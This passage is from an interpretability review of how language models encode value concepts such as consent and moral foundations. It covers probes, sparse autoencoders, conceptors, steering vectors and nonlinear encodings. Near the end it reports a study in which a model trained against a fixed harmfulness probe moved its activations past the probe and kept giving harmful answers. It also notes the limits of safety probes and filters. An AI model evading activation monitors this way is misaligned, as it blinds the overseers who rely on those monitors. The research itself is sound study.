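Nobody seems to have measured how much of a consent vector its conditions explain, but Reblitz-Richardson did something similar for moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of moral foundations. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Each dilemma had a matched neutral sentence, and Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe for each pair of foundations to distinguish the dilemmas from the neutral sentences.

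If d is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and a and b are the directions for the two foundations, the score is

S = ‖projection of d onto the plane spanned by a and b‖²

S is 1 if the dilemma's direction is a weighted sum of the two foundations' directions, and 0 if it is perpendicular to both. The table compares the plane of a dilemma's own two foundations with planes of foundations the dilemma doesn't involve.

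| Model | Own foundations | Other foundations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B, best layer for each pair | 0.118 | 0.044 |
| OLMo-2 1B, average over layers | 0.091 | 0.039 |
| OLMo-2 7B, best layer for each pair | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| OLMoE, best layer for each pair | 0.118 | 0.045 |

A random vector would score about 0.001 in the 1B model, but that baseline is too easy to beat because all the moral directions share a component. Other foundations are a harder baseline, and a dilemma's own foundations still explain more than twice as much as they do. Dilemmas that share a foundation also had more similar directions (mean cosine 0.27) than dilemmas that don't (0.20). The dilemma directions therefore seem to be partly composed of foundation directions.

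There isn't much of it, though. If d has the same cosine p with both foundations, and the foundations have a cosine of c with each other, then

S = 2p² / (1 + c)

With S at 0.118 and c at about 0.26, p is 0.27. A typical dilemma's direction is therefore about as close to each of its own foundations as two different foundations are to each other. By the same formula, the plane of care and authority should hold about 11% of the squared length of the loyalty direction, even though loyalty isn't made out of care and authority.

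### How much of the remaining 88% is noise?

Reblitz-Richardson interprets the unexplained 88% as mostly structure specific to the conflict, such as tension or the framing of a trade-off. That interpretation depends on how accurately the probes found the directions. Each dilemma probe had only 16 pairs of texts for training and four for testing, in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

The paper does check this. It retrains each probe on resampled versions of the 16 pairs and reports that 239 of 240 directions had an average cosine above 0.7 with the original, which it counts as stable. But resampling reuses the same texts, so even pure noise will resemble itself. If a direction is a difference in means and the texts contain no signal, the expected cosine between the original and a resampled version is about

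√(16/31) = 0.72

which is already above the threshold. The floor for trained probes is probably a little higher, because repeating a text teaches a classifier less than it adds to an average. The dilemma directions aren't pure noise, since they classified held-out texts well and lie closer to the right foundations than to the wrong ones. But the stability check can't tell us how noisy they are.

We can estimate the noise roughly from the foundation directions, whose resampled cosines were mostly between 0.80 and 0.85 in the layers that the paper treats as reliable. If we treat the probes as differences in means, two foundation directions from independent texts of the same kind would have a cosine of only 0.44 to 0.62. With half as many texts and the same noise per text, the cosine for dilemmas would be 0.28 to 0.45. Correcting for errors of this size raises the share that a dilemma's own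 foundations explain from 12% to between 38% and 76%, and raises the mismatched baseline in the same proportion. I wouldn't trust either end of this range very far, but noise could plausibly account for a large part of the 88% that the foundations leave unexplained.

Writing style could explain more of it, since the foundation sentences are plain statements and the dilemmas are short narratives. As reported earlier, two directions for care from different sets of texts had a cosine of 0.19 in the 7B model, so each explained less than 4% of the other. By that standard, explaining 9 to 12% of a dilemma direction is quite good. Reblitz-Richardson also found that the foundation and dilemma directions formed separate clusters, but that this separation disappeared within the space the six foundations span. He attributes the separation to style.

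A better experiment would add texts that involve two foundations without conflict, such as a nurse who relieves a patient's pain by following the doctor's orders. If the remainder represents conflict, it should mostly vanish for these texts. A second set of dilemmas for each pair would also help, because the cosine between the two resulting directions would show how much of a dilemma's direction any set of components could explain.

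The two foundations contribute almost equally to the part of the direction that lies in their plane, but this doesn't establish the paper's other interpretation, that the model holds both moral claims in tension instead of resolving them. The probe separates dilemmas from neutral sentences, and every dilemma for a pair mentions both concerns. The average would therefore be balanced even if the model settled each case immediately, half of them in favour of care and half in favour of authority.

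### Breaking foundation vectors into features

The dilemma experiment started with the components and tested whether they add up. Yu and colleagues instead started with the vectors for five moral foundations and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that point in nearly the same direction. For each foundation and layer, they kept the ten features with the highest cosine similarity, found the passages of web text that activated each most strongly, and had GPT-5.1 describe what the passages had in common. They instructed it to assign a moral label only when the evidence was strong.

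Some of the features clearly relate to the values they were found near. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, features near the care vector included ones for physical suffering and emotional distress, and those near the authority vector included ones for government regulation and roles in a hierarchy. In the base model, one of the few features labelled as sanctity was active on texts about the religious education of Christian children. No feature in any of the four models was confidently labelled as loyalty, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the limited sample of 50,000 documents.

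They call this decomposing the foundations, but they only list the ten features nearest to the vector. Those features could all be near copies of each other and together explain little of the vector. A decomposition would write the vector as a weighted sum of features and report how much of its length the sum recovers.

A more basic problem is that suffering and distress are kinds of harm, so either is enough for the concept to apply, whereas information and freedom are conditions of consent, which requires both. Either structure could show up as several features near one vector, so finding a cluster of features around consent wouldn't tell us which one it has. Sparse autoencoders are probably better at finding kinds than conditions, because they reward sparsity. A feature for surgical consent, which is a kind, is active on few texts, but a feature for the condition "nobody is applying pressure"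 would be active on nearly everything.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) found that a linear map could often recover the category an item belongs to, such as Japan for Osaka. The subspaces involved had roughly 150 to 250 dimensions and differed between domains such as places and professions, but had similar internal structure. If models represent kinds of consent in the same way, surgical and contractual consent could have matching structures in different subspaces, and a vector from one would transfer poorly to the other.

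### Steering with ten features

Yu and colleagues also used the features to steer the models. For each foundation, they scaled the ten features' vectors to length one, added them up and scaled the sum to length one. They measured how much this combined vector changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire. It had a larger effect than the original foundation vector in 17 of 20 model-foundation pairs. The difference was most useful where the original vector was weak. In the instruction-tuned Llama, for example, the original authority vector had less than a fifth of the care vector's effect, and the combined vector made up some of the shortfall.

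The combined vector is itself a single direction, so the experiment compares two directions and finds that the combined one has more effect. This does not establish that the features are the real components and the foundation vector a blurred average of them. At the highest strength in that Llama model, the combined vector also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for the foundation vector, so part of its larger effect may come from disturbing the model more.

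Steering with the features one at a time would reveal more about composition. If the concept of care consists of separate features for suffering and distress, amplifying the first should change answers about injuries more than answers about grief. If consent is also composed of simpler features, amplifying one for information should make the model more likely to treat a deceived patient's consent as valid, but not a coerced patient's.

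Some results hint that later layers can combine features that have simply been added together. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) trained Gemma 3 models to describe a feature in words when its vector is added to their activations. When two vectors were added at once, the 27-billion-parameter model described a joint concept. For example, it described "love and enthusiasm" plus "coffee and its contexts" as "love of coffee", and features for rivers and for overflowing as "river overflow". This doesn't require a stored vector for the love of coffee, which fits the third claim, that the combining happens later.

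These are selected examples, and a model trained to give short, sensible descriptions will tend to produce a sensible phrase from any two ideas. A sum also loses information that consent depends on. Adding vectors for "surgeon", "patient" and "threat" gives the same total whoever makes the threat, so a model that judges consent correctly must track roles in some other way.

### Conceptors and their version of AND

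Another approach represents each concept as a subspace and combines the subspaces with logical operations. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, do this with conceptors, which are matrices that keep some directions of an activation and shrink others. To build one, they collect activations from 100 pairs of contrasting sentences, such as positive and negative reviews, and pool both sides into a matrix X with one row per sentence. With N sentences in total,

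R = XᵀX / N

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and α controls how much the conceptor lets through. Along each principal direction of the data, C multiplies the activation by

γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²)

where σ is the average squared size of the activations in that direction. With α = 10, a direction with σ = 0.09 keeps 90% of its size, and one with σ = 0.001 keeps only 9%. An ordinary projection would keep each direction completely or remove it completely, so a conceptor is a soft projection.

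The logical operations need only the finished matrices:

NOT A = I − A

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

The AND of two conceptors keeps a direction only if both conceptors keep it. If they share a principal direction and scale it by a and b, their AND scales it by ab/(a + b − ab). Two multipliers of 0.9 give 0.82, while 0.9 and 0.01 give about 0.01.

How much survives depends on how much the two subspaces overlap. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured the overlap as the average squared cosine between the top ten directions of each concept, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The overlap was about 0.19 for political leaning and sentiment, about 0.34 for sentiment and depression, and about 0.50 for abortion and LGBTQ rights, which are closely related topics.

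Even 0.19 is far more than chance would give in a space of thousands of dimensions, but some of it is trivial because the method doesn't subtract the average activation, which is usually large and similar for all English sentences. If that average takes up one of the ten directions in both concepts, it contributes 0.10 on its own. The conceptors are also not very selective. At α = 10 they kept the equivalent of 189 to 198 directions, out of the maximum of 200 that 200 sentences can span. A "sentiment" conceptor therefore contains nearly everything that varies among its training sentences, including their topics and wording.

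To test the operations, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair of concepts. Of the four options, one reflected both concepts, one only the first, one only the second, and one neither. The table shows the average probability of the option that each operation was meant to favour.

| Concepts | Operation | Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
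| Politics and sentiment | AND | Both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Politics and sentiment | Sentiment AND NOT politics | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | AND | Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

All four effects have the right sign, but they are modest and come from the best settings for each method. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that AND needs overlapping concepts to be meaningful. Yet AND raised the probability of "both" about as much for the distant pair as for the related one, although for the distant pair this didn't make the model choose "both" more often.

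### Why this AND doesn't model consent

Combining conceptors with AND is a problem for consent, because it can shrink the representation of a patient who is both free from pressure and informed almost to zero. Suppose freedom from pressure lies along (1, 0) and information along (0, 1), so that this patient is at (1, 1). The conceptor for freedom multiplies the two coordinates by 0.9 and 0.01, and the one for information multiplies them by 0.01 and 0.9. Their AND multiplies both coordinates by about 0.01, which moves the patient to about (0.01, 0.01).

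The AND of two conceptors selects directions that belong to both concepts. Perpendicular lines meet only at zero, so the AND of their conceptors is almost empty, even though an activation can have a large component along both lines. AND is useful for finding what abortion and LGBTQ rights have in common, perhaps a general attitude to social questions. Consent instead requires an activation that has both features, because it means agreeing freely and knowingly.

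No other linear operation would fix this. If C is any matrix, then

C(1, 1) = C(1, 0) + C(0, 1)

If a linear function outputs zero for a patient who is free but uninformed, and zero for one who is informed but coerced, it must also output zero for a patient who is both free and informed. A feature that is active only when both conditions hold therefore needs a nonlinear step, such as the neuron at the start of this section. Once the model has computed the feature, it can still store the result along an ordinary direction.

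Conceptors are also limited as a steering tool because they pool both sides of a contrast and so don't point towards either. The political conceptor raised the probability of left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80 in a model that already leaned left. A conceptor built from examples of valid and invalid consent would probably also strengthen whichever verdict the model already tended to give.

### When combined features interfere

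Overlap helps when the aim is to find what two concepts share. When a model has to keep two concepts apart and use both, overlap seems to do harm. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested whether the angles between concepts predict which combinations a model will get wrong. Their measure, compositional interference, is

CI = max over i of (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where a₁ to aₙ are the directions relevant to the combination and the sum runs over every j other than i. It is the total overlap of the most crowded direction with the others, divided by the number of directions. For just two directions it is half the absolute cosine between them.

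They started with small transformers trained on simple commands such as "jump twice", where they could control which combinations the models had seen. Across models that neither failed completely nor solved the task, commands with higher interference had lower accuracy. They then tested pretrained language models on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, so that any failure came from combining them. When they grouped the questions by interference in Llama-3.2-3B, interference and accuracy correlated at −0.86. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similar patterns.

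Interference also predicted which facts a model could recall in English but not in another language. Chinese in Qwen was an exception, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese.

The likely reason is noise. As an earlier section showed, the closer together a model stores two features, the longer the readout vector a later layer needs to distinguish them. Close directions are harmful only because a longer readout vector also amplifies random noise in the activation.

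The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. Two concepts with similar directions usually have similar meanings, so a model might confuse them for reasons unrelated to geometry. Lu and colleagues ruled out command length and training frequency as explanations in the small transformers, but they did not test whether moving two directions apart in a language model reduces its mistakes. The angles also depend on preprocessing. Lu and colleagues had to subtract the average of each group of similar prompts before measuring them, because the raw angles mostly reflected the type of prompt.

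If the result extends to values, OLMo-2 1B should do worse on stories that require it to weigh loyalty against authority than on stories that weigh care against authority, because its directions for loyalty and authority were the most similar. Similar errors could occur with consent when a story combines conditions that have similar vectors. For example, if the model represents both coercion and deception mostly as wrongdoing, it should have trouble identifying which one occurred in a story that hints at both.

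### Sparse autoencoders don't give a final list of parts

All of this assumes that concepts are made from a definite set of simpler features. Sparse autoencoders were meant to find that set, but the features they return depend on how many the researcher asks for. A small dictionary of features might have a single feature for consent, which a larger dictionary may split into surgical consent, sexual consent and consent to website cookies. This is called feature splitting, and it would be harmless if the larger dictionary only added detail.

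Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over the role of a general one, is a worse problem. Suppose that a model's representation of a text about surgical consent contains two perpendicular unit vectors, one for consent in general and a separate surgical one. An autoencoder that uses a feature for each incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If it instead learns one feature that points along their sum, that feature needs a strength of only √2, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ for the same reconstruction. The penalty therefore favors letting the specific feature absorb the general one. The "consent" feature then doesn't activate on surgical texts, although it still activates on texts about contracts and police searches. A monitor that relied on it would miss consent in surgical texts, a gap that people are unlikely to check for.

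Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) documented this in *A is for Absorption* with features for the first letters of words, where the right answer is easy to check. One feature seemed to detect words that begin with S but did not activate on "short", because a feature for that particular word activated in its place. Labelling a feature from its strongest examples would not reveal such a gap.

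Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) then asked whether some dictionary size gives the correct units, and concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that none does. Small dictionaries were incomplete, since adding certain features from a larger one improved their reconstructions. But the features in large dictionaries weren't basic. When the team trained a second autoencoder on the first one's feature vectors, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for concepts such as scientists, Germany and fame.

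One response is to train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, so that the smallest must reconstruct the activations on its own. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced this design, called a Matryoshka autoencoder, and found that it reduces absorption. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders use it. Meng and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model matched the reference description for about 80% of the high-quality features that this training prioritises, compared with 56% of high-quality features in general. This suggests that the broad features are easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that they are the true components.

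A dictionary with many more features than dimensions can usually reproduce any vector exactly, and in infinitely many ways, so it is trivial that the consent vector can be written as a sum of features. The vector-sum claim is informative only if a few features are enough, dictionaries of different sizes give the same sum, and changing one term has the effect expected from its label.

### Neurons as the parts

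The neurons inside an MLP don't have this problem, because the model's design fixes them and two research groups studying the same model will always have the same list. Researchers mostly gave up on neurons because many of them seemed to represent mixtures of unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded for this reason that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, which helped motivate sparse autoencoders.

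*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges that view. It found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and it introduced a method for tracing a model's computations directly through its neurons. But a sparse basis may still be hard to interpret, because a computation could run through a few neurons that each respond to a mixture of things.

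Still, if the result holds up in other models, neurons are a reasonable place to start. Researchers would not have to choose a dictionary size, and a gap like the one at "short" would come from the model instead of the autoencoder's training. The conjunction claim would also be easier to test, because a model can compute a conjunction in its neurons. A researcher could run the model on the eight kinds of consent story and look for neurons that are active only when all the conditions hold.

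None of this would settle how a concept is spread over many neurons, and even a neuron with one clear job need not have a job as broad as "consent". Suppose 200 neurons matter, including one for signed forms, one for hesitant answers and one for threats from an employer. If neuron k has activation nₖ and writes along the vector wₖ, the MLP adds

n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n₂₀₀w₂₀₀

to the residual stream. The difference between the averages of this sum for valid and invalid consent is a single vector. Consent would then be 200 features to someone studying the neurons and one direction to someone studying the residual stream, without any disagreement about the facts.

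The conjunction could also be spread across several neurons. One neuron might detect informed agreement, and a neuron in a later layer might combine that result with freedom from pressure. Neither neuron combines all three conditions by itself, and a search of only the earlier layer would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't compute the conjunction. Dozens of neurons could also each respond to one kind of case, such as a patient who understands the risks and isn't under pressure from relatives. Deciding which of these neurons count as part of "consent" raises the same problem as choosing which contrasts to use when finding a direction.

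Finding a few neurons that control a model's answer doesn't settle whether a value concept is assembled from simpler features. An exploratory LessWrong discussion, *do we need sparsity afterall*, reports that changing about five neurons in late layers was sometimes enough to flip a model's decision, while more distributed behaviour required changing more. Neurons that late may only push the model towards a particular answer after it has done the judging elsewhere. To find the neurons used to judge consent, a researcher would have to show that silencing one group makes the model miss coercion but not deception, that silencing another does the reverse, and that the model's explanation of what went wrong changes to match.

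## Can a value concept be encoded nonlinearly?

A model can compute consent with a nonlinear step and still store the result along an ordinary direction, as the conjunction neuron in the previous section does. Calling a concept "nonlinear" can mean three different things:

- Storage: the model places the concept on a curve, or in bands of length along one direction.
- Readout: the model stores the ingredients along ordinary directions, but only a nonlinear function of them recovers the concept.
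- Response: when someone adds a vector to the activations, the effect on the output isn't proportional to the vector's length, or the effects of two vectors don't add up.

Suppose a model stores consent along a curve, with stories in which a patient agrees under threat at (1, 0), stories with mild pressure at (0.71, 0.71) and stories with no pressure at (0, 1). These points lie on a quarter circle, and there are no stories at (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of the straight line between its ends. A model could also store consent in bands of length along one direction. If coerced agreement were at length 1, valid consent at 2 and deceived agreement at 3, no single cut-off would separate valid consent from the other two.

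Suppose a model has one axis for whether a patient wants an operation (w) and another for whether she agrees to it (a), each 1 if true and 0 if false. Her answer reflects her will only when w and a match. A linear probe reading these two axes can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while the nonlinear function 1 − w − a + 2wa classifies all four correctly.

Only the first meaning describes a nonlinear encoding of the concept itself. The second describes a composition of linear features, and the third describes what happens after an edit.

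### Storing information by length

Small networks of an older type can store information in the length of a vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. These networks read one token at a time and keep everything in a single vector.

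The smallest networks gave each token one direction and marked its position in the sequence by scale, with later tokens added at smaller scales. Similarly, 4.72 is the sum 4 + 0.7 + 0.02, and you have to subtract the 4 before you can read the second digit. The networks produced the token with the largest scale, removed it and moved on to the next. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels it layer by layer.

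They tested it by trying to change one token in the stored sequence. In networks with a 64-number state, edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position almost never worked, while edits that used the onion's scales worked 87% of the time. Linear probes and standard nonlinear probes both failed to decode these states, and only probes that removed one token at a time succeeded. Comparing a linear probe with a standard nonlinear one could therefore miss this kind of encoding.

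In networks with a 1,024-number state, the linear edits worked every time, but the onion edits also worked 94% of the time. A successful nonlinear edit therefore doesn't prove that the network stores the information nonlinearly.

This refutes the claim that neural networks always store features as directions, but it makes an onion code for consent only slightly more likely. The small networks had to distinguish 270 combinations of symbol and position in 64 dimensions, and they always read the sequence back in order. A language model judging a story, however, needs to detect whether the patient was coerced without first decoding everything else. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, which also have far more features than dimensions, but they did not test this.

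### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt wanted counterexamples closer to how people steer language models. In his first experiment, published in November 2026, he used gradient descent to find a single vector that can steer a model towards any of four tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Which task the model is steered towards depends only on the length at which he adds the vector. This breaks the tenet of intensity as scaling, under which a longer vector should mean more of the same feature.

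His second experiment gives a counterexample to composition as addition. He found two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

Ordinary components can produce both effects. Suppose a later layer measures the strength α of the added vector with three neurons and combines them as

max(0, α − 1) − 2 max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

This is 0 up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, and is 0 again from α = 3 onwards. If the layer writes the result along the direction for negative sentiment, the vector produces negative sentiment only at strengths near 2. Three more groups of neurons that respond at other strengths could produce the other three tasks. In the second experiment, a neuron that is active only when both vectors are present could write the third task's direction and cancel the first two.

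Transformers also normalise an activation's length before each attention module and MLP, so the effect of adding a vector is unlikely to be proportional to the vector's length. If an activation has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns it by 45 degrees, but adding one of length 20 turns it by only 63 degrees.

In these constructions, the model could still store all four tasks along ordinary directions. Under Olah's tenets, the model adds a feature's vector when that feature is present. Steering relies on the converse, that adding the vector makes the model behave as if the feature were present. Hewitt's experiments refute the converse as a general rule, but they don't show how the model represents negative sentiment when it reads a negative review.

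One objection is that the vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent searched thousands of dimensions for a strange effect, and may have found a vector that ordinary text never produces. Hewitt sees no reason to call a difference in means or a sparse-autoencoder feature more natural. An average of high-dimensional activations is also an odd object, and optimised vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He challenges anyone who disagrees to define naturalness in a way that excludes his counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

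He is right that the critic should define "natural", but better steering is weak evidence that a vector is natural. A vector can steer well without matching anything the model uses on its own. If, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue, many different vectors have nearly the same effect, an optimiser could return any of them.

A vector could be defined as natural for a concept if texts expressing the concept shift the activation along it by about the amount used in steering. A difference in means meets the first condition, a shift along the vector, by construction. We could test Hewitt's vector by measuring how far ordinary texts for each of the four tasks shift the activation along it. If the shifts match the four steering lengths, the model uses a code based on length. Otherwise, the experiment shows how the model responds to activations it would not normally have.

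Either way, the result weakens one of the main arguments for linear storage, which is that additive steering works. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* also questions whether successful steering is evidence of linear storage. Shukla made steering vectors for 950 concepts, using four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B, and checked whether each vector's sparse-autoencoder decomposition contained the feature for its concept. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The autoencoder may be partly responsible, since autoencoder features often split or absorb one another.

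### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

A steering vector can also work on one prompt and fail on the next. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require curved representations. It keeps the assumption that every concept has a fixed direction but drops the assumption that independent concepts can have perpendicular directions.

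Take a prompt and a target concept, such as formality. Let v_d be the difference between the activation for a fluent answer that expresses the concept and the activation the model has now. It is a sum of contributions from many concepts:

v_d = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ

The cylinder's axis points along v_d. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts must cancel because v_d lies along the axis. For example, if formality contributes (1, 1) and the other concepts contribute (1, −1), the total is (2, 0).

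A steering vector comes from many prompts, so it rarely matches the axis for any one of them. Gao and colleagues describe the deviation in a plane perpendicular to the axis. One of the plane's directions comes from the target concept and the other from the main variation among the remaining concepts. In some sectors the deviation favours the target concept, and in others it favours competing concepts and so delays or suppresses the target.

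The sectors explain how one vector can help on one prompt and fail on another. In a two-dimensional example, the target concept's direction is at 0 degrees, the steering vector is at 20, prompt A's axis is at 30 and prompt B's is at 10. The steering vector is 10 degrees from both axes, so its cosine similarity with each is 0.98. But it is on the same side of A's axis as the target concept, and on the opposite side of B's axis from it, so the hypothesis predicts that steering will work better on A.

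Gao and colleagues argue that we can't reliably work out in advance which prompts are like A. Their argument uses the lemma that if a space of d dimensions contains more than d concept directions, different combinations of concept strengths can produce the same difference vector. For example, in two dimensions with concepts at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the difference (0.6, 0.8) could be one unit of the third concept, or 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. If the third concept is the target, it accounts for all of the difference in the first case and none in the second.

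The lemma is true, but it allows any combination of strengths. Superposition works because only a few features are active at once, and this restriction often makes it possible to identify the active ones. In the example, one active concept is a simpler explanation than two. How unpredictable steering has to be therefore depends on how sparse the concepts are, which the lemma does not specify.

The experiments used 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. When Gao and colleagues shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each prompt's axis, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. This fits the hypothesis, but shrinking that part also shortens the whole vector, which should by itself raise the strengths at which the concept appears and the text becomes incoherent.

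They also compared pairs of prompts for the same concept. If similar difference vectors meant similar sectors, these prompts should have needed similar steering strengths. The correlation was close to zero (−0.034), as the hypothesis predicts, but a noisy measure of when a concept first appears would also produce this result.

A rival explanation is that the problem lies in the concept rather than the prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the activation differences from individual training pairs point the same way, and concluded that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the target behaviour. Both explanations could apply to consent. If pairs about coercion and pairs about deception give different directions, their average will be a poor vector for either, and its effect will still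 vary from prompt to prompt.

### How much do nonlinear probes gain?

If models stored harm or honesty on a curve or in bands, nonlinear probes should often do much better than linear ones. The largest comparison is by Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, who trained probes on the WildGuardMix dataset, which has 86,800 training prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them written to deceive safety filters. Their own method extends a linear probe with products of the activation's numbers:

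score = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

They continued up to products of five numbers, and also tested a small neural network (an MLP) and a probe limited to pairs. The table gives F1 scores on the test set, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of harmful prompts that were flagged with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.

| Model | Linear | Pairs | MLP | Up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
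| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The full polynomial scored 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. This is a small gain given that, on Gemma, the polynomial has about 1.4 million parameters and the linear probe has about 5,400.

The gains were larger for prompts about individuals' private information and about social stereotypes, where the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate on Gemma. They were also larger on ToxicChat, a dataset the probes had not trained on, where the polynomial raised F1 from 46 to 58. It caught more of the toxic prompts than the linear probe (82% against 79%) and flagged fewer of the harmless ones (8% against 12.5%). A better-placed cut-off can't explain that gain, because moving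 a linear probe's cut-off would improve one of these figures only by worsening the other.

Even this gain can come from how the probe combines features that the model stores linearly. Suppose a model stores violence and fraud along two perpendicular directions, and people label a prompt harmful if it is severe on either. Prompts at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then harmful, while one at (0.5, 0.5) is not. The third point lies halfway between the other two, so any linear score gives it the average of their scores, which can't be below the cut-off if both of theirs are above it. A nonlinear probe can separate the third prompt from the other two by taking the larger of each prompt's two coordinates.

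Nonlinear probes seem to detect truthfulness no better than linear ones. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes at every layer of three models on four datasets and found almost identical accuracy curves. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), MLP probes did worse than two kinds of linear probe at classifying true and false statements. Because an MLP can approximate any linear classifier, its worse performance must be due to how it was trained, for example to overfitting. These comparisons can therefore understate how well a nonlinear probe could perform.

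*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models that comply with harmful requests so that their activations moved to the harmless side of a probe. It did the same for honesty with Qwen3-14B. A single linear probe and a set of 16 nonlinear probes gave similar trade-offs between harmfulness and usefulness. If harm were encoded nonlinearly, the nonlinear probes should have worked better.

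The result depended on whether the researchers kept updating the probe. With a fixed probe of either kind, the model learned to move its activations across the probe's boundary and continued to give harmful answers. With updated probes, its behaviour changed, sometimes oddly. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Afterwards, a newly trained linear probe could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before.

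Evidence on nonlinear steering is harder to compare. A LessWrong post, *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, describes methods that rotate an activation towards a concept's vector while keeping its length fixed. These methods outperform ordinary addition on several benchmarks, but the post points out that nobody had properly tested whether the fixed length causes the improvement. If it does, the most likely reason is that addition pushes activations to lengths the model rarely produces. The improvement would then reflect how the model responds to unusual lengths rather than how it stores concepts.

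### What a successful linear probe leaves open

A linear probe can work perfectly on a curved encoding. On the quarter circle from the start of this section, projecting onto the direction (−0.71, 0.71) gives −0.71 for threats, 0 for mild pressure and 0.71 for no pressure. These scores put the stories in the right order but don't show that the encoding is curved. Linear probes can also read circular features, such as the days of the week.

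The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the concept. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harm probes stayed about equally accurate when moved from a base model to its fine-tuned successors, though the direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that only sounded harmful. A linear feature for alarming vocabulary could account for much of the probes' accuracy even if the model encodes actual harmfulness in some other form.

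Finding one good direction for a concept doesn't rule out others. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found about 20 directions for deceptive arguments in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. They counted directions by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction, which tends to overcount. A linear subspace with many dimensions would yield many directions, but so would a curved surface that extends through many dimensions, because each direction would capture part of it. The count is therefore equally consistent with linear and nonlinear encoding.

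Hardly anyone has tested whether moral concepts in the narrower sense are encoded nonlinearly. Reblitz-Richardson trained only linear probes for the moral foundations. Xu and colleagues also chose linear probes for ethical frameworks, describing the result as a "lower bound" on how clearly the model separates them. This is reasonable, since a linear probe's success shows that some of the information is easy to read, but it doesn't show what a nonlinear probe would add. Unrestricted nonlinear probes would not settle whether the encoding is nonlinear either, because of the non-linear representation dilemma.

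There is therefore little direct evidence that language models encode value concepts nonlinearly. Nobody appears to have shown that a model represents consent, harm or fairness along a curve or in ranges of vector length. The closest work concerns beliefs. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, another LessWrong post, reproduces research from the interpretability company Goodfire on curved surfaces that represent a model's probability estimates, and argues that steering should follow the curve.

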